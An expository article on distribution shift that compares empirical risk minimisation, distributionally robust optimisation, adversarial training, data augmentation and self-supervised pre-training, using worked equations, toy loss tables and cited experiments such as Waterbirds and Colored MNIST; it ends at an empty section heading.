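# Data augmentation and self-supervised pre-training as approximations to worst-case robust learning

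## Training for the worst case under distribution shift

Machine learning models learn from examples, and the usual training methods assume that the examples a model meets in use will resemble the ones it learned from. Often they do not. Take an image classifier that has learned to recognise dogs, birds and cars from a large collection of ordinary photographs. Its users then give it photographs from a tilted camera, photographs taken at dusk, and pencil sketches. A tilted dog is still a dog, and a person barely notices the tilt, but the classifier may well get it wrong, since its training data held few tilted pictures or none. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a difference between the distribution that supplies a model's training data and the one that supplies the data it meets in use. (A distribution, here, assigns a probability to every possible pair of an image and its label.)

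One way to prepare for such shifts is to specify all the distributions the model might encounter and train it to perform as well as possible on the worst of them. Most practitioners use simpler methods, in which they train on large and varied data, randomly transform their training images, and pre-train on unlabelled data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) proposes interpreting these methods as approximations to worst-case training.

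### From the average loss to the worst-case loss

Write $x$ for an input such as a photograph, $y$ for its correct label, and $f$ for a predictor, the function that turns inputs into guesses. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that is small when the guess is good and large when it is bad. Given $n$ training examples, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on them:

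$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Nearly all of modern machine learning trains models by minimizing some version of the average loss on the training examples. This works well when new examples come independently from the same distribution $P$ as the training examples, because an average over many draws from $P$ lies close to the expected loss under $P$. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) lists three ways it fails: the examples are too few and leave whole regions of the input space empty, the labels contain errors, or the model is used on a distribution other than $P$. More data of the same kind helps with scarcity but not with distribution shift, since adding upright daylight photographs to a training set gives the model no examples of sketches.

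The *worst-case objective*, also called the minimax objective, replaces the single distribution $P$ with a collection $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, the *uncertainty set*, against which the predictor is meant to be safe:

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures the predictor's error on one example. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}$ averages this loss over the distribution $Q$, which represents one set of conditions, such as photography at dusk. The maximum picks out the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which $f$ has the highest average loss, and the minimum selects the predictor for which this highest loss is smallest. Because the maximum is taken after $f$ is chosen, improving a predictor on dusk photographs does not lower its maximum loss if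 it does worst on sketches.

A solution to this problem guarantees that, for every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, the expected loss is at most the value of the objective. This guarantee does not extend to distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, the objective reduces to ERM.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) methods optimise a worst-case objective of this kind directly. They were developed before machine learning adopted them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with the first example, a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf's uncertainty set contained every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Sets of this type are still used, but they can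 include implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance. Three other kinds of set matter more for classifiers.

### What an uncertainty set can contain

**Interventions.** A causal model gives each variable a mechanism that produces it from its causes. For an image, the causes might be the object, the camera angle, the light and the medium. An *intervention* changes one variable or mechanism and leaves the others alone. Dusk changes the light, tilting the camera changes the angle, and sketching changes the medium. Schölkopf and colleagues model environments as interventions, where an *environment* is a set of circumstances, such as a place, a time or an instrument, that produces its own data distribution. Their uncertainty set consists of all distributions that a chosen class of interventions can produce.

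Such a set can include very large changes and combinations of conditions that nobody has yet recorded. It also affects which inputs a predictor can safely use. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a credit score based on a person's debts and address. Paying off debts probably makes a person more likely to repay the next loan, but moving to a richer neighbourhood probably does not, so a score that relies on the address will fail once applicants start moving to raise it. To use this kind of set, somebody has to supply the causal model. This is hard for photographs, because the data are pixels and the causal variables have to be inferred from them.

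**Reweightings.** A second kind of set keeps the observed examples and changes how often each occurs. If $Q$ makes some example twice as common as $P$ does, its weight $dQ/dP$ is 2. A divergence measures how far the weights stray from 1:

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. The choice $\varphi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$-divergence. The uncertainty set is then the ball of all $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most some radius $\rho$, and the worst $Q$ in it shifts weight towards the examples with the highest losses.

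In one special case, no example may receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. The worst case is then the expected loss on the worst-off subpopulation that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, such as the worst tenth when $\alpha = 0.1$. This subpopulation need not be identified in advance. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2021) tested a $\chi^2$ ball on images of handwritten digits mixed with a few typewritten ones, without marking which were which. Compared with ERM, the robust classifier lost 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits and gained 1 to 2 points on typewritten ones.

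When the subpopulations are known, the set can be smaller. In *Group DRO* the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ groups $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every other mixture of the same groups. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the maximum over infinitely many mixtures comes down to a maximum over $m$ numbers:

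$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}} \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell].$$

Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds so that the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified least well, was only 60.0%.

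Reweighting cannot give positive probability to an example that has probability zero under $P$. If all the training photographs are upright and 3% were taken at dusk, reweighting can produce a distribution that consists mostly of dusk photographs, but it cannot add tilted ones.

**Displacements.** The third kind of set moves the examples themselves. Its classical form uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of earth and asks how much work it takes to reshape it into another:

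$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Here $z$ is an example, $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving it to $z'$, and $M$ is a transport plan that moves all of $P$ onto $Q$. A ball around $P$ in this distance includes distributions with images that never occurred in the training data. In classification, one usually wants to change only the image, so *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) sets the cost of changing a label to infinity.

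An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits how far examples move on average, so the worst distribution may leave most examples where they are and move a few very far. Kuhn and colleagues show that for a convex loss with bounded slope on an unbounded space, the worst-case expected loss over a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ equals the ordinary expected loss plus $r$ times the steepest slope of the loss. Moving an ever smaller fraction of the examples ever farther approaches this value. The *∞-Wasserstein* distance rules this out by limiting the largest move, so no example moves farther than $r$ in a ball of radius $r$.

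How to measure distance between images is a separate choice. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a small rotation looks harmless to a person but changes many pixels, so a ball in pixel distance describes the effect of tilting a camera poorly. They specify the permitted changes directly, as rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The *transformation set* $T(x)$ of an image $x$ contains all the versions of it that such a rule permits.

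### How moving each example leads to adversarial training

With transformation sets, the maximum over distributions takes a much simpler form. Let $\mathcal{Q}_T$ contain every distribution that one can obtain from $P$ by replacing each image $x$ with some member of $T(x)$ and keeping its label. Then

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_T} \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

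To prove the equality, we first show that the left side cannot exceed the right. Every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_T$ comes from moving each $x$ to some $x'$ in $T(x)$, where the loss is at most the maximum over $T(x)$, and taking expectations gives the inequality. For the other direction, moving every $x$ to the point in $T(x)$ with the highest loss gives a distribution in $\mathcal{Q}_T$ whose expected loss equals the right side. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for ∞-Wasserstein balls, under mild conditions which ensure that a worst point exists. *Adversarial flows* (2024) has a version in which inputs may move within a ball but labels stay fixed.

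A toy case with two photographs makes the equality concrete. Suppose a classifier has these losses:

| | upright | tilted | dim | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| average | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

There are nine ways to pick one version of each photograph. The worst is to tilt the dog and dim the bird, which gives an average loss of 1.0, the same as the average of the two row maxima. But a tilted camera tilts every picture, and dusk dims every picture. If the uncertainty set contained only these uniform shifts, the worst case would be 0.75. Letting each example shift independently can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a predictor that is safe against $\mathcal{Q}_T$ is also safe against the uniform shifts. However, it has to guard against mixtures that no camera produces.

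Minimising the right side of the equality is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in this form for tiny changes to pixels, the kind that an attacker might use to fool a network:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $S$ is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The procedure alternates between two tasks. For each training image it searches for a harmful $\delta$, usually by *projected gradient descent*: take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, return to $S$ if the step led outside it, and repeat. Then it updates $\theta$ in the ordinary way, using the altered image in place of the original.

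*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) notes that an ordinary Wasserstein ball contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so the worst case over the ordinary ball is at least as bad.

### Why the direct solution is hard

The set must be large enough to include the shift that actually occurs, but a set that is too large can contain images whose labels are no longer right (a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9) or distributions that will never arise. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a broad divergence ball can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible conditions. Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an open question and offer rules of thumb, such as holding out parts of the training data that differ from one another and choosing the settings that perform best on the worst part. With interventions, training data come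 only from observed environments, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that the additional error may be arbitrarily large when these differ from the possible ones.

The inner maximum is itself hard to find. Gradient ascent finds it reliably only if the loss is concave in the input, meaning shaped like a single hill, and a neural network's loss generally is not. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a very common type, so an efficient method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist. In practice, the difficulty depends on the transformation. For small pixel changes, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate peaks of nearly the same height, so any of them served almost as well as the highest. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues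 found a jagged landscape in which gradient search often stops at a minor peak, while trying every point on a grid finds far more damaging transformations.

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem of many local peaks in another way. They replace the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma\, c(z,z_0)$, subtracted from the loss, for moving an example from $z_0$ to $z$. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalised loss has a single peak, which gradient search finds quickly. But a large $\gamma$ permits only small moves, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness.

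Searching for the worst case slows training. Engstrom and colleagues tested each image on a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. They estimate that a grid search inside the training loop could easily make training 100 or 1,000 times as long. They instead use *worst-of-k training*, which draws $k$ random transformations of an example and trains on the one with the highest loss. With $k=10$, each step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each, and training takes roughly six times as long. The method of Sinha and colleagues takes five to ten times as long as ERM.

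Even with a perfect optimiser, Group DRO may gain little over ERM if the network is large enough to memorise its training data. Once the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is close to zero on every group too, so a predictor that is nearly optimal for ERM is also nearly optimal for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and blond men were the smallest group. With standard settings, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. They differed only when a strong penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, with Group DRO reaching 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

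### Data augmentation and self-supervised pre-training

*Data augmentation* means training on randomly transformed copies of examples whose labels stay the same. Each time the training procedure comes to a photograph, it draws a transformation $t$ from some fixed distribution $\pi$ (a random crop, a mirror image, a slight rotation, a change of brightness) and computes the loss on the result. The objective is

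$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\big[\ell(f(t(x)),y)\big],$$

which is ERM on an enlarged dataset. It contains no maximum, and the extra cost is small, because each step still handles one version of each image. The knowledge enters through the choice of transformations. Whoever puts mirror images on the list asserts that mirroring does not change the label, which is true of dogs and false of road signs that point left or right. Hanselle and colleagues group augmentation with related techniques such as Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and of their labels. In their scheme such methods change the distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set, and the set contains nothing else.

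*Self-supervised pre-training* addresses a different shortage, that of labels. The model first trains on a pretext task, which uses unlabelled data and takes its targets from the data itself. This produces an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. Practitioners then either fine-tune the encoder on a small labelled dataset or leave it unchanged and train a simple classifier on the representations. There are many pretext tasks, but three families dominate.

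In *contrastive learning* the procedure makes two random views of each image, usually with the same crops and colour changes that augmentation uses. It trains the encoder to give the two views similar representations and to give other images, the *negatives*, dissimilar ones. If $s(u,v)$ measures the similarity between two representations, $z$ and $z^{+}$ belong to the two views, and $z^{-}_1,\dots,z^{-}_N$ belong to the negatives, a common form of the loss is

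$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z,z^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z,z^{-}_j)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the most similar negatives count. The loss is low when the encoder could pick the matching view out of the whole line-up. No human label enters anywhere.

Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. The language model BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by predicting missing words from the words on both sides. For images, the procedure hides a large share of the patches in a picture, and the model reconstructs them from the rest. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so any text or image can be used for training.

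Image–text pre-training takes its targets from captions that people have already written. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, which has one encoder for images and another for text. A contrastive loss trains the two encoders to place each image's representation close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in a large batch. The trained model can then classify images without further training, using a short caption written for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". It picks the class whose caption has the representation closest to the image's.

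## The argument that ordinary training approximates the worst case

The uncertainty set of Schölkopf and colleagues, call it $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{int}}$, contains every distribution that the allowed interventions can produce. Training data come only from a smaller collection $\mathcal{E}\subset\mathcal{Q}_{\text{int}}$ of environments that somebody has observed or can simulate, so the problem they pose for practice is

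$$\min_{f}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{E}}\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where the hat marks an average over a sample from $Q$. Their case that pre-training on diverse data, data augmentation and self-supervision approximate this problem is informal, and they prove no theorem about how close the approximation comes. Written out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

1. A robust predictor should have a low loss under every distribution that an allowed intervention can produce.
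2. Transforming a training image artificially while keeping its label amounts to an intervention.
3. Training can replace the maximum over interventions with an average over randomly drawn ones.
4. A richer training corpus carries information about more of the distributions in the set.
5. Self-supervision extracts features from unlabelled data that later tasks, unknown at the time of training, will need.

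If all five hold, a model trained with the three practices should do reasonably well on the worst distribution in the set, even though its training never involved searching for that distribution.

### Why a transformed image can stand in for an intervention

*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows when augmenting data is equivalent to intervening on how the data are produced. Suppose a mechanism $\tau$ produces the input $x$, and the label is $y=f(x)+\text{noise}$, where $f$ is here the true labelling function. Once both exist, augmentation replaces $x$ with a transformed version $gx$ and leaves $y$ unchanged, like rotating a finished photograph. An intervention changes the mechanism so that it produces $gx$, like tilting the camera, and the label is then $f(gx)+\text{noise}$. If $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every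 input, the augmented data have exactly the distribution that the intervention would have produced. Mirroring the road signs mentioned earlier violates this condition.

The condition concerns only the labels, so the simulated interventions may still differ from those the model will face. For example, rotating or cropping a photograph does not turn it into a pencil sketch.

### From the maximum to an average

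Schölkopf and colleagues treat augmentation as a way to specify the set $\mathcal{E}$. A designer who lists rotations and shifts is naming the interventions the model should be robust to. They then propose relaxing the problem by sampling from the interventional distributions and minimising the expected loss over the augmented images, perhaps using a search algorithm to find a good subset of transformations.

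Let $P_t$ be the distribution of photographs after the same transformation $t$ has acted on all of them, and let $\pi$ be the distribution from which the training procedure draws $t$. For any predictor $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\ell]\;\le\;\max_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{t}\,\ell(f(t(x)),y)\Big].$$

Augmentation minimises the left-hand term, and adversarial training minimises the right-hand term. The middle term is the worst case over interventions that affect every photograph alike. In the earlier example of the dog and the bird, the three terms are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 when augmentation draws the upright, tilted and dim versions equally often.

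The inequality on the left guarantees that the average is no higher than the worst case, but it doesn't limit the gap between them, so premise 3 does not follow from it. For premise 3 to hold, some further property of the loss, the predictors or the transformations must keep the gap small or prevent it from affecting which predictor is best.

### What diverse data and self-supervision are supposed to add

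Schölkopf and colleagues use "a richer training set" to mean data from a broader distribution than $P$, such as a huge collection of text or images from many sources. Since the training method is still ERM, they write that the broader distribution can improve generalisation only if it is diverse enough to contain information about the other distributions in $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{int}}$. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) describe the same rationale for foundation models, the large models that developers pre-train once and adapt to many tasks. The hope is that exposure to very varied data gives a representation the inductive biases it needs on unseen distributions.

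*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) offers some support from synthetic data. It measures the diversity of pre-training data by its effective support size, $\exp(H(\theta))$, where $H$ is the entropy of the hidden parameter $\theta$ that distinguishes one data source from another. Eight equally common sources give a value of 8. If one of them supplies 93% of the data and the other seven supply 1% each, the value falls to about 1.5. Models with more diverse pre-training data had lower prediction errors, both on test data like their training data and on shifted data. But computing this measure requires knowing $\theta$, and although the designer of a synthetic dataset knows it, the collector of a web corpus does not. The measure also depends only on how many sources there are and how evenly they occur, so a high value does not show that the training data include the source that matters later.

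The link between self-supervision and the worst case is looser. A pretext task makes the model learn about $P(x)$, the distribution of the inputs, but Schölkopf and colleagues say only that this information may be useful for an unknown later task. They describe a central challenge as finding features that are informative about the process that generated the data, and their principle of independent causal mechanisms implies that $P(x)$ can be uninformative about the labels.

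### Why nobody can check the diversity in advance

An obvious objection to the causal approach is that one huge model could be trained on so many interventions that it generalises across all of them. Schölkopf and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and concede that bigger models and datasets often do well on distribution-shift benchmarks in the short term. They respond that we cannot test a priori whether the data are diverse enough, and that if they are not, the error on unseen shifts may still be arbitrarily high.

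Jalaldoust and Bareinboim support the warning with *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* by Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), which studies what a learner must assume about the relation between the training and test distributions to succeed. According to Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, the consequence is that with no information relating the two, no rule on the training distribution controls the loss on the test distribution.

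Their running example shows where the difficulty comes from. A panel of people answers moral questions, such as whether to test a drug that raises intelligence on a volunteer who may suffer lasting mental harm. Each answer depends on the question $x$ and on the respondent's unrecorded moral values $u$:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid x,u).$$

In a hypothetical survey, half the respondents are consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and half are deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong in themselves. The survey doesn't record who holds which view, and half of all answers are yes. Perhaps every consequentialist says yes and every deontologist says no, or perhaps everyone is torn and answers at random. The data fit both explanations equally well. A larger sample of the same kind would not separate them, nor would a thousand panels from different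 countries if each had the same even split. Yet on a new panel with 90% consequentialists, 90% of answers would be yes under the first explanation and 50% under the second. So data can be diverse in many respects and still lack variation in the one that changes later, and if that variable is unrecorded, nobody can look up whether it varied.

Developers usually combine these practices, so it is also hard to attribute the benefits to any one of them. Schölkopf and colleagues list this among the open problems and note that it is often unclear which "trick" to use on a new task, even for someone with an intuition about the useful invariances.

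### The three substitutions

Ordinary training changes the worst-case objective over the real shifts in three ways. It replaces the real set of shifts with a chosen one, the maximum with an average, and the task loss with a surrogate loss, such as the error in reconstructing hidden patches.

| Method | Shifts used in training | Maximum or average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training on observed environments | those that somebody recorded | maximum | task loss |
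| Adversarial training | those in a chosen transformation set | maximum, found approximately | task loss |
| Data augmentation | those that the designer can simulate | average | task loss |
| Supervised pre-training on diverse data | those that happen to be in the corpus | average | usually the loss of another task |
| Self-supervised pre-training | those in the corpus, plus any simulated ones | average over examples | surrogate loss |

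The table shows that even the direct methods take the worst case over a chosen set of distributions, which stands in for the full set. Schölkopf and colleagues make this substitution when they replace $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{int}}$ with $\mathcal{E}$. Augmentation also replaces the worst case with an average. Self-supervised pre-training makes both substitutions and replaces the task loss as well. Fine-tuning afterwards restores the task loss, but usually as an ordinary average over a small labelled dataset.

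The remedy depends on which substitution is at fault. Searching harder for the worst transformation doesn't help with a shift that is missing from the set. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give a clear example on Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. In one setting, the correlation in the target environment is the reverse of that in the training environments. ERM, Mixup and Group DRO all reach only around 10% accuracy. Group DRO takes a true maximum over the training environments, but none of them contains the reversed correlation. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method reaches 76% by extending the set. It assumes that the mechanism that produces the label stays the same, constructs other target distributions that are compatible with the training data, and trains against the worst of those.

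A poor surrogate loss causes a different failure. If contrastive learning uses random colour changes to make its two views, it rewards the encoder for discarding colour. This helps with recognising dogs but severely harms the encoder's ability to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. Neither more data nor a more thorough search for bad transformations would restore the lost information.

### What "approximates" can mean

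Three claims of different strength hide in the statement that average training approximates worst-case training. Suppose that only three predictors are available, with these losses on upright, tilted and dim photographs:

| Predictor | upright | tilted | dim | average | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

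ERM on upright photographs selects A. Augmentation with equal shares of the three versions selects B, and worst-case training selects C.

**Similar loss value.** The average loss may lie close to the highest loss. For predictor C it does, and for B it does not. If the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every available predictor, average training is nearly as good as worst-case training. To see this, write $A(f)$ for the average loss and $M(f)$ for the highest, and let $f_A$ and $f_M$ be the predictors that minimise them. Then

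$$M(f_A)\le A(f_A)+\varepsilon\le A(f_M)+\varepsilon\le M(f_M)+\varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the bound on the gap, the second holds because $f_A$ minimises $A$, and the third holds because an average never exceeds the maximum. A small gap at $f_A$ alone would be enough, since the other steps do not use the bound.

The two objectives can have quite different values and still select the same predictor. If C were not available, both would choose B, although its average loss is 0.35 and its highest is 0.60. If one predictor is the best under every distribution in the set, it minimises any average of the losses and also their maximum. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) proves a result of this kind for classifiers that should ignore an attribute with $K$ possible values, such as the hospital a medical note comes from. Suppose a procedure could rewrite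 each text exactly as it would have read under each of the $K$ values. In the distribution made up of all the rewritten versions, the attribute would have no connection with the label. The best classifier for that distribution is also the best under each intervention that fixes the attribute, so no classifier has a lower worst-case loss. The result depends on the rewriting being exact. Akbar and colleagues state a similar fact for a model in which hidden causes affect both input and label. A predictor that minimises the loss when inputs are assigned independently of those causes also minimises the worst-case loss over all reassignments that stay within the range of inputs that already occur.

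**Better worst-case performance than ERM.** This claim requires only that the practice improve on ERM. In the table, augmentation lowers the highest loss from ERM's 0.90 to 0.60, although worst-case training would have reached 0.45.

In informal discussions of approximation, it is easy to mistake the last of these claims for the others. An experiment in which augmentation beats ERM on tilted photographs establishes only the last claim. Schölkopf and colleagues give reasons to expect such an improvement when the simulated interventions and the pre-training corpus suit the later shifts. They do not bound the gap or give a condition under which the best predictors coincide, so these results must come from other work.

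### Does augmentation involve a worst case at all?

Long before anyone read augmentation as protection against shifts, it had a different justification. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), start from the observation that ERM relies on a very crude estimate of the data distribution, with all the probability sitting exactly on the training examples. They spread it out, giving each example $x_i$ a small cloud of probability $P_{x_i}$ around it, its *vicinity*:

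$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x),y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

Adding shifted and rotated copies of written characters to a dataset is a special case, in which each cloud stretches along the directions that leave the label unchanged. Another special case gives a familiar formula. If the cloud is Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the predictor is linear and the loss is the squared error, then

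$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[(y-w^{\top}(x+\epsilon))^2\big]=(y-w^{\top}x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2,$$

because the noise has mean zero and the cross term vanishes. Training on noisy copies is therefore ridge regression, ERM with a penalty on large weights.

Chapelle and colleagues tested vicinal training by separating handwritten 1s from other digits, with 250 training examples of each kind. A hard-margin support vector machine, which is a standard linear classifier, had an error of 3.34%, compared with 2.54% for vicinal training with clouds whose width adapted to each example. Neither the method nor the test involved a distribution shift, and the gain came from a better estimate of a single distribution. The researchers also applied the principle to unlabelled data. In a simulated problem with 20 labelled points, adding 100 unlabelled ones lowered the error from 5.0% to 4.3%.

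One of their results nevertheless connects an average with a worst case. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes and the clouds shrink towards zero width, the boundary with the lowest vicinal risk tends towards that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. With very narrow clouds, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the few examples closest to the boundary, so minimising the average amounts to moving the boundary away from them.

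Hanselle and colleagues build their classification on the older view. They describe a robust learning method by three choices. The *reference distribution* $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the training data, possibly enriched. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}})$ contains distributions around it. The decision rule $\Phi$, which they call a disambiguation principle, turns the many expected losses in the set into one number:

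$$\min_f\;\Phi_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}})}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

| Method | Reference distribution | Uncertainty set | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | training data | one member | none needed |
| Vicinal training, Mixup | enriched training data | one member | none needed |
| DRO | training data | a ball around it | worst case |
| Distributionally favourable optimisation | training data | a ball around it | best case |

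The last row covers methods for corrupted data, which assume that the true distribution is more favourable than the observed one. Hanselle and colleagues treat augmentation as a remedy for having too few examples, and list adversarial training and DRO separately as remedies for distribution shift. Under this classification, augmentation involves no worst case, because its set of distributions has only one member and there is nothing to maximise over.

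Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put the same procedure inside a robust problem. They rewrite the search for the worst perturbation $\delta$ of an example as a search for the worst distribution $\lambda$ over perturbations:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\max_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

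Maximising the expected loss over distributions $\lambda$ of perturbations gives the same value as maximising the loss over single perturbations, because a distribution concentrated near the worst perturbation has an expected loss arbitrarily close to the largest loss. Random augmentation then corresponds to fixing $\lambda$ in advance, for instance as Gaussian noise. Robey and colleagues call such fixed choices suboptimal and argue that optimising $\lambda$ can bring larger gains. Their solution weights each perturbation in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold $\mu$, and gives no weight to perturbations whose loss is below $\mu$.

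The dog from the earlier table illustrates the effect. Its loss is 0.2 upright, 0.9 tilted and 0.4 dim. Drawing the three versions equally often gives an expected loss of 0.5. Drawing them in proportion to their losses, which corresponds to $\mu=0$, gives 0.67. With $\mu=0.3$ the upright version is never drawn and the expected loss is 0.83. With $\mu=0.4$ only the tilted version is drawn, and the expected loss is 0.9.

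The two classifications describe the same computation, and a formula from Hanselle and colleagues joins them. Divide the training set into groups with shares $p_g$ and average losses $\ell_g$, and combine the losses as

$$A_\tau=\tau\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{\ell_g/\tau}=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_g q_g\ell_g-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

$A_\tau$ tends to the ordinary average as $\tau$ grows and to the highest group loss as $\tau$ approaches zero. Suppose the groups are the upright, tilted and dim versions of an augmented dataset, in equal shares, with average losses of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.75. Then $A_\tau$ is 0.53 at $\tau=1$, 0.66 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.74 at $\tau=0.01$. This follows from the right-hand side, where an opponent chooses new shares $q$ for the three versions, subject to a penalty with weight $\tau$ for departing from the original shares. Augmentation corresponds to the limit of large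 $\tau$, where the penalty keeps the shares at their original values.

The choice between the classifications still affects practical decisions, such as how often to apply each transformation. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes two philosophies of augmentation, one that adds samples that could plausibly have come from the population and one that adds adversarial samples so that the model withstands a distribution shift. If 3% of the photographs a deployed model receives are dim, someone who wants a better estimate of the population will dim about 3% of the training images. Someone who wants the model to work reliably at dusk will dim many more, and will raise the share further if the model keeps failing on dim images.

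The classifications also lead to different next steps when a model trained with augmentation fails on tilted photographs. Under Robey and colleagues' classification, the next step is to improve the fixed distribution by shifting weight towards the harmful tilts. Hanselle and colleagues treat augmentation and worst-case training as separate components, so one can keep the augmented data as the reference distribution and put an uncertainty set around it. Either way, a low average loss on augmented data does not certify the model against its worst transformation. The augmented distribution is only one of those the transformations can produce, so its average loss gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a guarantee requires an upper bound.

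## When the average over augmentations and the worst case give the same predictor

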